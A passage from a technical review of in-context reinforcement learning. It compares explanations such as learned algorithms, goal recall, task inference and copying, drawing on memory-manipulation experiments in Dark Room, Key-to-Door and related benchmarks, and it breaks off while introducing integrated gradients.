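Kwon and colleagues also varied the attempts themselves by reordering the middle of each attempt, splicing attempts together, or inserting a random token that stopped a program from running. The table shows the average rewards for Qwen-3.5-9B with ten items in the prompt. ScienceWorld scores can be negative because some mistakes carry a penalty of 100 points.

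| Content of the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| The model's own history of attempts | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| History with the middle reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| History with attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| History with a random token inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

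The damaged attempts worked about as well as the intact ones. On MBPP+, attempts at another task halved the reward, and random code reduced it further. The researchers conclude that useful material must be real attempts at the current task, but need not be correct or in order. The ScienceWorld results support this conclusion less, because attempts at another task did about as well there as the model's own history, and only random actions were clearly worse.

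The format of the reward also mattered. When words ranging from "failure" to "success" replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld, flipping them did reduce performance. Some of the insensitivity to rewards may therefore come from difficulty using bare numbers.

In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for rewards, using a method that also puts them into words. Before answering a question, the model attempts similar questions, and the majority answer among eight attempts is treated as correct. The model is then told whether each of its answers was right and writes feedback on it. With these rewards, Qwen2.5-7B usually scored between 70% and 71.5% in one test, compared with less than 69% with spurious rewards. But spurious rewards still beat having no such context, and questions from an unrelated subject generally helped least. These results fit Kwon and colleagues' conclusion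 that relevant material helps even when the reward is wrong.

Rewards can also help when a separate program uses them to choose what goes into the prompt. In the programming tasks, showing the model its highest-scoring attempts worked better than showing it the lowest-scoring ones. In this case the model can improve just by copying, because the program selects the better attempts.

### When only the reward reveals the goal

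In a programming problem, the prompt describes what the program should do, so a model can judge whether an earlier attempt looks right and write a better one without seeing the earlier one's score. In Dark Room, the agent has no such description, and without the rewards its own record would contain no information about where the goal is.

An agent that improves from its own experience in Dark Room must therefore be using the rewards, so the finding that missing rewards make little difference cannot apply there. It could apply if the record came from an expert who knew the goal, because the cell where the expert stops reveals the goal's location. Copying thus explains learning from demonstrations much better than it explains learning by trial and error.

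Kwon and colleagues exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their conclusions, and did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. The language models they used learned from text, where predicting the next word seldom depends on a numerical reward. A model trained on Dark Room histories must predict the actions of agents whose behaviour changes after they find the goal, so using the reward lowers its training loss. Some copying may remain, such as the imitation of incompetent behaviour that Marks suspected.

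### Preferences in place of rewards

A purpose-trained model does not need numerical rewards if its context contains some other evidence about the task. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong and colleagues replaced the rewards with preferences. At each recorded step, the model sees the state, two possible actions and a label for the preferred one. One version keeps the training method of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the optimal action. Another, called In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO), also does without optimal actions and learns by minimising the sum over recorded steps of

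−log σ(β[log T(a⁺ | s, D) − λ log T(a⁻ | s, D)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and T is the probability the model gives an action in state s after reading the record D. The preferred action is a⁺ and the other is a⁻. The constant β sets the scale, and λ, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to raising the probability of the preferred action than to lowering that of the other.

A bandit experiment gives the clearest evidence that the model uses the labels. The training records contained comparisons between pairs of arms, which the researchers chose at random from a set of 20. How often an arm appeared was therefore unrelated to its quality, and a model that copied the choices would have picked arms at random. ICPO found good arms in new tasks, with lower regret than Double Thompson Sampling, an algorithm designed for such comparisons. The arms had the same features in every task, which probably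 helped ICPO, as it helped the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

Dong and colleagues also tested their models on unseen goals in the 10×10 Dark Room. With high-quality records, the preference-trained models matched a Decision-Pretrained Transformer that had access to rewards. With poorer records, the reward-trained model did better.

These preferences contain more information than Dark Room's rewards. The researchers generated them from the optimal advantage of each action, which measures how much return the agent would lose by taking that action instead of the best one. If the agent earns 1 for every step on the goal, moving away from the goal instead of toward it usually delays arrival by two steps and reduces the return by 2. The label then favours the move toward the goal with probability σ(2), or about 88%, even when the agent is far away. A reward of 0 would only rule out the agent's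 current cell as the goal.

The Dark Room records also make some copying possible. After each comparison, the agent took the preferred action, so its path tended to drift toward the goal. A model could learn something about the goal's location from the path, without using the labels.

Comparisons of whole trajectories were harder to learn from. If neither trajectory reaches the goal, both have a return of 0 and the label is equally likely to favour either. If one earns a single reward and the other none, the label favours the rewarded trajectory with probability σ(1), or about 73%. In all the navigation tests, the models received their comparisons in advance and could not gather more, so the results show what they can learn from a record but not whether they would search for the goal themselves.

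## How the behaviour is measured and what each view predicts

Most published scores for in-context reinforcement learning combine how well an agent searches for a goal with how well it uses what it has found. Researchers usually plot the return in each episode, averaged over many runs. Because the weights stay frozen, a lasting rise in return must come from the context.

Small differences between such curves can arise by chance during training, so *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* trains each model three times and compares models on the same tasks. In Key-to-Door, it counts a difference as consistent only if it exceeds one opened door per 500 steps, has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and has the same direction in all three training runs.

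### Regret, normalised scores and time to the first reward

Return per episode does not show how much reward the agent lost on the way to a good policy. Cumulative regret does. For K episodes, Lee and colleagues define it as

Σₖ [V(π*) − V(πₖ)]

where V is a policy's expected return, π* is the optimal policy for the task, and πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k. With the Dark Room goal at (7, 2), the best possible return is 16. An agent that earns 0, 8 and 16 in its first three episodes has this regret:

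| Episode | Return | Regret | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 − 0 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 − 16 = 0 | 24 |

Cumulative regret levels off once the agent plays perfectly. Regret is measured against an agent that already knows the goal, so even an agent with perfect recall accumulates some while searching. If each episode has a one-in-eight chance of finding the goal, that agent's total regret is about 120 on average. A second agent that searches twice as well but wastes one step in every later episode would have lower regret for about the first 70 episodes and higher regret after that, so which agent looks better depends on when the test stops.

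Normalised scores make tasks with different reward scales comparable:

(r − r_random) / (r_reference − r_random)

A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches the reference strategy. Laskin and colleagues used UCB as the reference in their bandit experiment. UCB is not the best possible strategy, so a model can score above 1. If the reference is the best possible strategy, no model can score above 1 on average.

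Two further measures help separate searching for the goal from returning to it. The number of steps to the first reward depends only on the search, since the agent has no reward to recall yet. Comparing the first attempt with later ones shows how much the agent gains from its record. Both measures can mislead if they leave out failed runs. Suppose five of ten runs find the goal after 10 steps and the other five have not found it after 200. The average over successful runs is 10 steps, which makes the search look much better than it is. It is better to plot the share of runs that have found the goal after each number of steps.

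### What a rising curve leaves open

The average return rises under goal recall because more and more runs have found the goal, and under task inference because the record rules out more and more cells. A model may also imitate the improvement in its training data. Later episodes in a learning history are usually better than earlier ones, so the model can predict well by acting a little more competently than in the episodes in its context.

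This habit cannot help the agent find a hidden goal, because walking more purposefully to the wrong cell still earns nothing, but it could affect what happens after the agent first finds the goal. Suppose an agent earns 0, 0, 8, 10, 13 and 16 in successive episodes of one run. It needs the reward to go from earning 0 to reliably earning anything. But the climb from 8 to 16 could come from an algorithm that gradually spreads value outward from the goal, or from imitating source agents that took several episodes to stop wandering. A gradual rise within a single run therefore counts against the simplest form of goal recall, but is only weak evidence for a learned algorithm.

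### Which tasks count as unseen

In a fair held-out test, researchers set aside whole tasks before collecting training data and don't use them for any source agent, demonstration or tuning run. Setting aside part of each learning history is not enough, because training would still include the same goal from the rest of the history. Researchers also need to say what is new about the test tasks, such as the goal's position, the layout or the rules.

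The original Dark Room experiment does not clearly meet this standard. Laskin and colleagues separate training and test tasks in their pseudo-code, and they mention "hold-out test-set data" when describing the demonstration experiment. But they do not specify in the main text or appendix which Dark Room goals they withheld, or how many.

The 2,000 histories amount to about 25 for each of the 81 goals. If each history's goal were drawn at random from all 81, the chance of missing a particular goal would be (80/81)²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2 in 100 billion. Even in the 17×17 room, which has 289 possible goals, 2,000 random draws would miss only about 0.3 goals on average. Unless the researchers withheld some goals, the model had trained on all of them. The Dark Room curves would then be good evidence that the model uses its context to identify the goal, but not that it can return to a goal absent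 from training.

In Key-to-Door, by contrast, 2,000 random draws from the 6,561 tasks would include about 1,720 different ones, so a randomly chosen test task would be new about 74% of the time. The other test tasks would be familiar and could still raise the average. In Watermaze, the goals are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. But if 4,000 training goals were spread evenly over 81 equal patches of the arena, each patch would contain about 49, so a test goal that never appeared in training can still be very close to several that did.

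Lee and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by training on 80 goals and testing on 20 others. In each environment, *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* uses 256 test tasks that never occur in training. In two environments, it also runs the agent for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. In one version of these longer runs, the layout stays the same. In another, it changes while the agent keeps its memory, so the key's old position becomes misleading.

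### Memory, exploration and credit assignment

An agent that fails to open the door in Key-to-Door may never have found the key, may have found it and forgotten where it was, or may not have learned that picking it up matters. The score alone does not distinguish these failures of exploration, memory and credit assignment.

Exploration can also hide forgetting. As *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* notes, an agent that has forgotten the key's position may find it again by searching, but it cannot recover a cue that appeared only once. In that paper's 8×8 room, an agent could visit all 64 cells in a fixed order by looking only at its current coordinates. It would need about 32 moves on average to find the key and another 32 to find the door. If every attempt lasted until the door opened, this agent would open seven or eight doors in 500 steps without remembering any positions. A fair memory test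 should therefore include a memoryless searcher for comparison.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions that help separate memory from credit assignment. A policy's memory length is the smallest n for which its choice of action depends only on the last n observations and actions. The credit-assignment length of a situation is the smallest n for which the best action earns more over the next n steps than any worse action. When an agent is five steps from a known Dark Room goal, moving closer brings the first reward on the fifth step and any other action delays it, so the credit-assignment length is 5. From the centre of the room, it is never more than 8. Even if a model does assign credit in Dark Room, the task tests this ability only over short distances.

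Ni and colleagues built two mazes that differ in credit-assignment length. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent's first observation contains a cue that shows which way to turn at the far end of a long corridor. The agent receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind, so it learns at once that it should keep moving. It needs to remember the cue for the whole episode, but the credit-assignment length is 1. In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start. Going to look at it brings no benefit until the final turn, so the credit-assignment length is the whole episode.

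Transformer agents solved the passive version with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while agents using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, began to fail at 250. In the active version, both failed at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute the Transformers' failure to credit assignment, since these agents could remember for much longer and did reach the junction. The agents learned the task by changing their weights, so the result is good evidence about training but weaker evidence about what a frozen network can work out from its context.

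Tests with the same name can also measure different abilities. In Ni and colleagues' Key-to-Door task, picking up the key brings no benefit until the door, so credit assignment spans the whole episode. In Laskin and colleagues' version, the key earns a reward immediately. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) finds that memory studies have few environments in common, and that many test memory for object locations but neglect the order of events.

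### How far back the agent must remember

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, classify memory tests by comparing the context length K with the correlation horizon ξ. For an event that lasts one step, the horizon is

ξ = t_r − t_e + 1

where t_e is when the event happens and t_r is when the agent needs the information. If ξ is at most K, the event is still in the context and the test measures short-term memory. If ξ is greater than K, the agent needs long-term memory, such as a recurrent hidden state that carries information beyond the context. To test only long-term memory, an experimenter has to make K smaller than the shortest horizon in the task.

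In their corridor experiment, a Transformer agent with a context of 14 steps did well when the horizons varied from 7 to 22, but failed when every horizon was 22. The shorter horizons had hidden the limit of its memory. If all horizons from 7 to 22 were equally likely and the final choice had two options, an agent that remembered the cue only within its context and guessed otherwise would still succeed about 75% of the time.

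In Dark Room, the horizon can be short because an agent that stays on the goal keeps receiving rewards. Suppose the agent is on the goal at step 20, when the episode ends, and then takes five moves to return. It chooses the last move at step 25, so ξ = 25 − 20 + 1 = 6, and a context of six steps is enough. In the harder room, the agent is rewarded only on arrival, so the same route gives a reward at step 5 and a horizon of 21. A ten-step context would therefore exclude the necessary record of the reward in the harder room but could include it in the ordinary one.

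Cherepanov and colleagues also distinguish declarative memory, for facts within a single episode, from procedural memory, for skills that carry over between episodes or environments. A remembered goal position fits neither category well, because it is a fact that carries over between episodes. Treating all the episodes of one task as one long episode solves this problem. They treat memory and credit assignment as one ability to connect events over time. Separating the two is better for explaining Dark Room, because recalling the goal requires memory but not credit assignment.

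Replacing remembered information is a different ability from keeping it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) joined several T-mazes together so that each new cue replaced the last. An LSTM agent succeeded in nearly every setting, while a Transformer agent mostly failed. But the Transformer also succeeded only 50% of the time, the same as an agent without memory, in a maze with one junction and a five-step corridor, where there was no earlier cue to replace. Its failures in longer mazes therefore don't show a specific problem with replacing information. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains poorly when rewards are rare.

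### Predictions of the four views

Suppose an agent has found the goal at (7, 2) and returned to it several times. Before the next episode, an experimenter makes one of the changes in the table. The predictions are for the simplest version of each view.

| Change | Learned algorithm | Goal recall | Task inference | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the history | Learns from the beginning again | Searches again | Treats every goal as possible again | Falls back on typical training behaviour |
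| Reorder the steps, keeping each reward with its cell | Little change if it uses the whole record at once, worse if it relies on a trend | No change | No change | Loses the sequences it was following |
| Falsify the rewards by moving them to another cell | Goes to the false cell, then adjusts to new rewards | Goes to the false cell and keeps returning while the record lasts | Goes to the false cell, then considers other goals | Still goes to (7, 2) |
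| Hide the goal in a new layout | Improves through trial and error, perhaps slowly | Remembers the goal once found, but may not know a route | Does badly if no training task had a similar layout | Repeats routes already in its context, including detours |
| Start far from any visited state | Wanders until it reaches a state whose value it has estimated | Goes straight to the goal | Goes straight to the goal | Has no nearby behaviour to copy |

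Clearing the whole history separates the views least, since all four predict that performance will drop to about its first-episode level. Removing only the rewarded steps separates them better. Under goal recall, the model would start a new search. Under task inference, it would still rule out the empty cells and search the rest. Under copying, it could continue along the old path to the goal.

Reordering the steps separates two versions of goal recall. The rule Marks proposed sends the agent to where a rewarded episode ended, so it depends on which step came last, whereas a rule that looks up the rewarded cell works with the steps in any order. An exact posterior sampler is also unaffected by order, although the bandit models of Chen and colleagues were sensitive to it.

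False rewards distinguish copying from the other views in the first episode after the change. Separating the other views takes longer, because the agent must first visit the cell with the false reward and find no reward there. An agent that only recalls rewards has no reason to stop going to that cell, while a learning algorithm or a model inferring the task can use the missing reward as evidence.

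The distant start tests whether the agent needs experience of the states along its route. Temporal-difference learning with a separate value for each cell gives the agent no direction in parts of the room it hasn't visited. But if the algorithm's features let nearby cells share values, the agent could also go straight to the goal. Researchers therefore need to specify before they see the result which version of a view they are testing.

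A changed history may also lower a model's return simply because it is unlike the training data. Laskin and colleagues randomly masked input tokens during training, with a probability of 0.3 in most environments and 0.5 in the 17×17 room, so their models were trained on missing information but not on shuffled steps or false rewards. A useful control is an equally unusual change that should not matter on any of the four views, such as swapping two early failed episodes. If that also lowers the return, the model may be reacting to the unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of useful information.

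## What happens when the stored history is cleared, shortened or swapped

If a frozen agent's behaviour depends on its record of the task, changing that record should change where the agent goes next. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes an early test of this with RL², a recurrent method from 2016. The researchers trained a version that lost its hidden state between episodes but was told after the first episode which task it was in. They concluded that the ordinary agent carries a belief about its task from one episode to the next. However, the goal in their navigation problem was always at the left or right end of a corridor, so knowing the task was the same as knowing where the goal was. Their conclusion therefore fits an agent that remembers the goal's location as well as one that infers the task.

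*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026) reports more detailed experiments with a Transformer called Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM). RSM stores recent and older experience separately, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

### A 32-step buffer and a four-token summary

RSM keeps its latest steps in a buffer that holds up to 32 records. Each record contains an observation, the previous action and the reward that followed. The network can attend to every record in the buffer, but older experience remains only in a summary of four tokens, each a list of 256 numbers. When the buffer is full and another record arrives, the network writes a new summary and empties the buffer.

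To write the summary, the network places four learned queries after the last record. They attend to the old summary and to all 32 records, and a learned linear map P turns their outputs W into the next summary:

Z_{b+1} = P(W_b)

Here b counts the 32-step segments. Each new summary replaces the old one, so nothing carries over automatically. If the agent found the key in the second segment, the network has to include the key's position in every later summary or lose it. In a 500-step task, the summary is replaced 15 times.

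RSM learns from its own rewards over 8 million steps, using an actor-critic method, whereas the models of Laskin and colleagues imitate saved histories. Each training update replays whole tasks and passes the error signal back through every rewrite of the summary, with no target set for the summary's contents. If a stored position helps the agent reach the key 300 steps later, training can strengthen every rewrite that preserved it. In a card-counting task, cutting this signal at each boundary lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 91.4%, still far above the 68.0% of a model with no carried summary.

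In this version of Key-to-Door, the start, key and door are in hidden cells of an 8×8 room and stay there for 500 steps, with at most 50 actions per attempt. RSM opened an average of 29.1 doors per task, while a model trained without the carried summary opened 2.0. RSM's success rate rose from about 15% on the first attempt at a task to over 80% by the ninth. Even a systematic search without memory would open only seven or eight doors, so most of RSM's success depends on what it carries forward. The form of the record mattered less at this length. A Transformer with its full history opened 27.4 doors, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, opened 29.6.

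### Shortening the record

The researchers also trained a Transformer whose layers each attend only to the last 40 records. It opened 24.1 doors, fewer than RSM but far more than the model without a summary. This is plausible because an agent that knows the way needs about a dozen steps per attempt, so 40 records hold about three successful attempts, and each new success puts the route into the window again. The network also has three layers, and each can pass on what the one below has gathered, so information can in principle come from 117 steps back.

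Shortening the context is a weak test of what an agent remembers because the effect changes as the agent improves. It hurts most before the first success, when the useful events are still far apart. Cherepanov and colleagues require a context shorter than every gap between an event and its use, but in Key-to-Door these gaps shrink as the agent improves. The same problem affects Laskin and colleagues' finding that near-optimal learning needs two to four episodes of context.

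### Clearing the summary and blocking access to it

Clearing the summary of a model trained with one shows what that model relies on, whereas a model trained without a summary may have learned to compensate over millions of training steps. At every boundary, the researchers replaced RSM's summary with the blank one it has at the start of a task and left the buffer unchanged. This removed the summary's benefit in all four test environments and all three training runs.

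In card counting and long maze runs, RSM with its summary cleared did much worse than the model trained without a summary. RSM had not learned to do these tasks with the buffer alone. Part of the drop may have occurred because its training never included a blank summary late in a task.

Blocking leaves the summary in place but stops the network from attending to it. The researchers subtracted a number β from the attention scores of the four summary tokens, which multiplies their weights by e^(−β) before normalisation. With β = 2, each token keeps about 14% of its former weight relative to the buffer records, and with β = ∞ it keeps none. Performance fell further as β grew. With access fully blocked, RSM opened about as many doors as the model trained without a summary. Blocking the earlier records in the buffer reduced performance about as much, so the agent needs both its recent steps and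 its older experience.

These results show that the summary is necessary, but not which information in it the network uses. The summary might hold the key's position or only a signal that the search is over, and losing either would lower the score.

### Giving the agent another task's memory

In the transplant experiment, the researchers swapped summaries between tasks. Suppose the key is at (2, 6) in one task and at (5, 1) in another, the donor task. Just before step 257, they replaced the first task's summary with the one the same network had written at that point in the donor task, leaving the weights and the room unchanged. On its next attempt, the agent went to the donor task's key cell first far more often than it did with its own summary or a blank one.

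This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that remembered content steers behaviour. Damage or confusion could lower the network's score, but would not be expected to make it favour (5, 1) over the other 63 cells. Unfamiliar input is also a poor explanation, because the same network wrote the transplanted summary after the same number of steps. In card counting, the transplant also made the model give the donor's counts, until the next rewrite moved its answers partly back toward the true ones.

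The result is also evidence against the agent replaying a stored sequence of moves. Each task has its own start cell, so the moves that led from the donor's start to the donor's key would usually end somewhere else when made from a different start. To reach (5, 1), the agent has to combine the stored information with its current position.

The transplant does not show whether the agent recalls the goal, runs a learned algorithm or infers the task. The donor's summary could hold the key's coordinates, a set of values that rise toward the key, or a belief that the key is there, and all three would send the agent to the same cell. Stored coordinates are plausible because the researchers could read the key's row and column from the summary with a linear formula, though they could read the door's position less well. A better test would change only the part of the summary that encodes the key's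 position.

For the rest of the task, the misdirected agent opened fewer doors than an agent with a cleared summary, although it had seven more chances to rewrite the false information. An ideal agent would check the donor's cell, find no key and start searching. The simplest form of goal recall predicts that an agent will keep acting on a false memory. But keys never moved during a training task, so training never required the network to correct such an error, whatever method it uses.

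*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a similar experiment with language-model agents that save notes in files. The first time an agent's context was replaced, the researchers kept its notes, erased them or swapped them for notes from another task in the same environment. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points (29.4 in a shopping environment), and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. The agents clearly used their notes, but success rates cannot show whether agents with swapped notes pursued the other task's goal. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of stored content than the visits to the donor's key.

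### The limits of keeping everything

A complete record should be at least as useful as a summary, since it contains everything the summary was made from. The researchers tested this in 4,000-step runs, where the layout either stayed the same or changed every 500 steps. The table shows the number of doors opened in Key-to-Door. Memo writes summaries as RSM does but keeps all of them.

| Model | First 500 steps | Last 500 of 4,000 steps, same layout | Each later layout, when layouts change |
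|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| RSM, adding to the summary instead of replacing it | 29.8 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Full-history Transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| No carried summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

In the unchanged room, RSM came close to the best possible result. If the start, key and door are spread evenly over the room, an agent that always takes the shortest route would open roughly 50 doors in 500 steps. The full-history Transformer opened 28.2, although it stored about a hundred times as much data as RSM and had recorded the key's position many times.

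The decline may occur because irrelevant steps dilute attention, or because the model never trained on such long records. To test the effect of stored history, the researchers cleared it after every attempt in a maze. Memo reached 22.2 goals in the last 500 steps with clearing, compared with 1.8 without it. The full-history Transformer declined in both cases, to 0.7 goals with clearing and 0.8 without, so its accumulated records cannot fully explain its decline.

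Two other studies suggest that the length of the training contexts strongly affects performance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a model in a Dark Room with safety costs. After 10 episodes, the version trained on 300-step contexts was ahead, with a return of 0.834 against 0.751. By episode 50 its return had fallen to 0.532, while the version trained on 1,500-step contexts had reached 0.980. Both could read 1,500 steps during the test, so a long record alone does not prevent good play.

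A Transformer can also keep improving when its context grows well beyond the length used in training. In *ReLIC* (2024), a simulated robot uses camera images to look for small objects in unfamiliar houses. The researchers trained it with contexts of 4,000 steps and tested it with 32,000. Its success rate stayed above 50% from the twentieth episode onward and passed 55% after 80 episodes. A version that could not attend to earlier episodes did not improve.

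Two features of ReLIC may help with long records. Its attention includes learned keys and values that don't correspond to any recorded step, so the network can attend to these when nothing in the record is relevant. The researchers also shuffled the order of older episodes during training, and performance was worse without the shuffling. A model trained this way cannot depend on a steady trend of improvement in its context, so in-context improvement does not have to come from continuing such a trend.

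### When the old record becomes misleading

After a layout change, the old positions of the key and door are wrong, and most of the models in the table opened fewer than two doors per layout. RSM averaged 9.4, but it opened at least one door in only 34% of the later layouts. Dividing 9.4 by 0.34 gives an average of about 28 doors in the layouts where it succeeded, nearly as many as in its first room. RSM usually failed to find the new route, but it remembered the route well once it had found it.

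The model without a carried summary opened a door in 72% of the later layouts, more than twice as many as RSM, but it could not return to what it had found. It had no memory of old layouts, so its higher rate suggests that outdated memories interfere with the search. The researchers could not identify which memories were responsible.

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in agents with seven kinds of memory. They measured how strongly each past observation affected the agent's estimate of future reward. In games where the current screen shows everything that matters, older observations should have no effect, but with all seven kinds of memory, much of the influence came from them. Unusual events could then disturb the agent's choices long after those events stopped being relevant. The same tendency could explain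 why an old layout keeps affecting the search, although Wang and colleagues did not study layout changes in Key-to-Door.

RSM did better when the maze changed. The walls and goals changed every 1,000 steps, but each action kept the same effect, so part of the record remained useful. On the fourth maze, RSM reached 23.0 goals per 500 steps, compared with 26.6 at the end of a run in a single maze. The version that adds to its summary instead of replacing it reached 0.4. Over repeated attempts in a single maze, that version's summaries had drifted steadily in one direction and grown to tens of times the size of RSM's.

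A learned algorithm that worked on any task should search elsewhere when the old cell no longer gives a reward. The many failures are only moderate evidence against the claim that these models had learned such an algorithm, because none of them had been trained on layout changes, and a procedure that works well under its training conditions can fail under others.

### Training agents to replace what they know

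Shchendrigin and colleagues trained agents on tasks where information regularly goes out of date. In their chained T-mazes, only the latest cue matters. An LSTM agent succeeded in every run with ten corridors of random length. Fast and Forgetful Memory, an agent whose memories fade at set rates, solved five corridors of fixed length every time, but its success rate fell to 0.03 when the lengths varied. Fading on a schedule can work when the latest cue is always the same age at the junction, but when corridor lengths vary, the agent has to forget in response to a new cue.

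An LSTM can replace an old memory because it has a forget gate, a learned control that sets how much of the memory to keep at each step. Shchendrigin and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, succeeded in only a few of the tests with changed maze sizes. A GRU, which has simpler gates, did better than the plain network but worse than the LSTM. This supports their view that adaptive forgetting helps. But the GRU in the Key-to-Door experiment opened only 1.6 doors per new layout, even though it also had gates. A network with gates still has to learn during training when to replace a memory.

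Shchendrigin and colleagues' harder task, Color-Cubes, has three coloured cubes in a 5×5 grid. The agent has to fetch one cube after another while the others occasionally jump to new cells, so it must update its memory of the cubes that moved and keep the other positions. Every agent scored 0, with or without memory. The researchers suggest that the memories cannot update selectively, but the agents could equally have failed to learn the task for some other reason, such as poor exploration.

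### Looking up stored pieces of experience

If the behaviour depends on recalling the right part of the past, a model with an explicit lookup should be able to reproduce it. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* describes such a model, RA-DT. In the standard 10×10 Dark Room, its network reads only the last 50 steps, half an episode. A separate store starts empty and receives each episode after it ends.

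At every step, a program turns the recent steps into a vector and finds the 50 stored pieces that resemble them most. It then ranks these pieces by

score = similarity + α · return

where the return is that of the whole episode the piece came from. Both terms run from 0 to 1, and α is normally 1. A perfect match from a failed episode might score 1 + 0 = 1, and a looser match from the best episode 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The network receives the winning piece together with the steps that followed it.

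On 20 unseen goals in this room, RA-DT's returns rose over 40 episodes to nearly the best possible level, while the same network without the store did not improve. A lookup that favours successful episodes can therefore produce the rising curve that started the debate without the network learning a procedure for updating values or policies. RA-DT also beat Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, even though their contexts held two full episodes. The comparison is weaker evidence about Algorithm Distillation at its best, because the training data came from only 80 agents, while Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 histories.

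RA-DT does more than replay what it retrieves. In one example with the goal at (4, 6), it followed a successful retrieved path at first and then departed from it. When the retrieved path had failed, it took a different route. Before finding a goal, it tended to visit nearly every cell. But in some failed episodes it got stuck, such as by going back and forth between (3, 9) and (4, 9) until time ran out. The researchers attribute these loops to training on action prediction, which does not teach a model to judge whether an action is useful.

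Training also determined whether the network used the store. When it was trained with pieces drawn at random from all tasks, most of them came from rooms with a different goal and did not help predict the next action. The network learned to ignore them, and then ignored useful pieces during the test too. Training with pieces from the same task worked better, and training with pieces that also resembled the current situation worked best.

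The lookup became less effective as the tasks grew harder. In rooms of 20×20 and 40×20 cells, RA-DT improved but stayed below the optimum. In mazes, it was the only method whose returns rose over 30 episodes, but it earned about 0.4 in unseen mazes, compared with 0.65 in familiar ones. On unseen robot tasks and video games, it scored higher on average than the other methods but did not improve from one episode to the next.

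In many of those tasks, the agent can observe everything it needs, so an earlier episode may add little. This cannot explain every failure, because the agent could not see the goal positions in one set of robot tasks. The agent can also retrieve only what it has already done. If it steps onto a hidden goal by chance, it can retrieve that success later, but a robot arm that has never closed a box has no success to retrieve. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did not improve on these unseen tasks either, so the experiments provide no evidence that they had learned a more general procedure that RA-DT lacked.

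## What the model computes from the states and rewards it has stored

Swapping summaries between tasks shows that remembered content affects what an agent does, but not what form that content takes. To find out, researchers have to look at activity inside the network. Fang and Rajan did this in small mazes that resemble Dark Room but make it much harder for the agent to rely on anything stored in the weights.

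In Dark Room, the coordinates (7, 2) refer to the same cell in every task, so training can build the room's layout into the weights. Fang and Rajan instead gave each state a code, a list of numbers, and used new codes in every test, so a code that stood for a corner in one room has no fixed meaning in the next. To use its record, the network must work out from the recorded moves how the codes are arranged. It has one clue, which is that nearby states have similar codes, much as neighbouring spots in a real room look alike.

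Fang and Rajan's network is a Transformer with only three layers, trained like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a query state from a record of exploration. They used 5×5 grids and seven-layer tree mazes, whose passages branch and never rejoin. The network received its exploration data from outside and did not choose where to search.

Once the record held a single rewarded visit, the network's return was close to the best possible, and it did better than Q-learning on the same data. The Transformer had been trained on many such mazes, while Q-learning starts each maze with no information that the states form a grid or a tree. The comparison therefore shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not that the Transformer is a better learner in general.

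The network took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. This is good evidence against copying, which would repeat the detours. Goal recall could also produce shortcuts, but only if the network can work out the goal's direction from codes it has never seen.

### Reading a map from the network's activity

Linear decoding tests whether a network's activity contains a particular piece of information. The researcher collects the list of numbers h that the network produces for each of many states, and fits a formula such as

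position ≈ Wh + b

where the matrix W and the vector b stay the same for all states. If the formula also gives the right positions for states it was not fitted to, the activity contains the position in a form that later layers could easily use.

With this kind of analysis, Fang and Rajan found that the network places the states of a grid on an internal map, and that its representations line up across rooms with different codes. Nearby states in a room have similar codes, so a formula fitted to one room could recover part of the layout from the codes alone. But a formula that carries over to another room must depend on something the network has computed, because the codes of the two rooms are unrelated.

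Two cells with similar codes are probably close together, but the similarity doesn't indicate the direction from one to the other. The network can combine the distance suggested by the codes with the direction given by a recorded action, such as a move "right" from the first cell to the second.

Once the network has a map, it computes the angle from the current state to the goal and moves in the closest available direction. Suppose the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 2). The goal is three columns to the right and one row up, at an angle of arctan(1/3), or about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right.

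In a grid without inner walls, an agent can plan with this angle alone. Every move that brings it closer to the goal along either axis lies on a shortest path, so it doesn't have to compare routes. It can also cross cells for which it has no recorded moves, which explains the shortcuts. Following the angle would fail if a wall stood between the agent and the goal, because the agent would keep moving into the wall.

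### Tracing a choice back to particular records

Decoding shows what information is present, but not which records affect the choice. One way to find out is integrated gradients, a method that compares the actual input x with a baseline x′ from which the researcher has removed some information. The method gives input i the score

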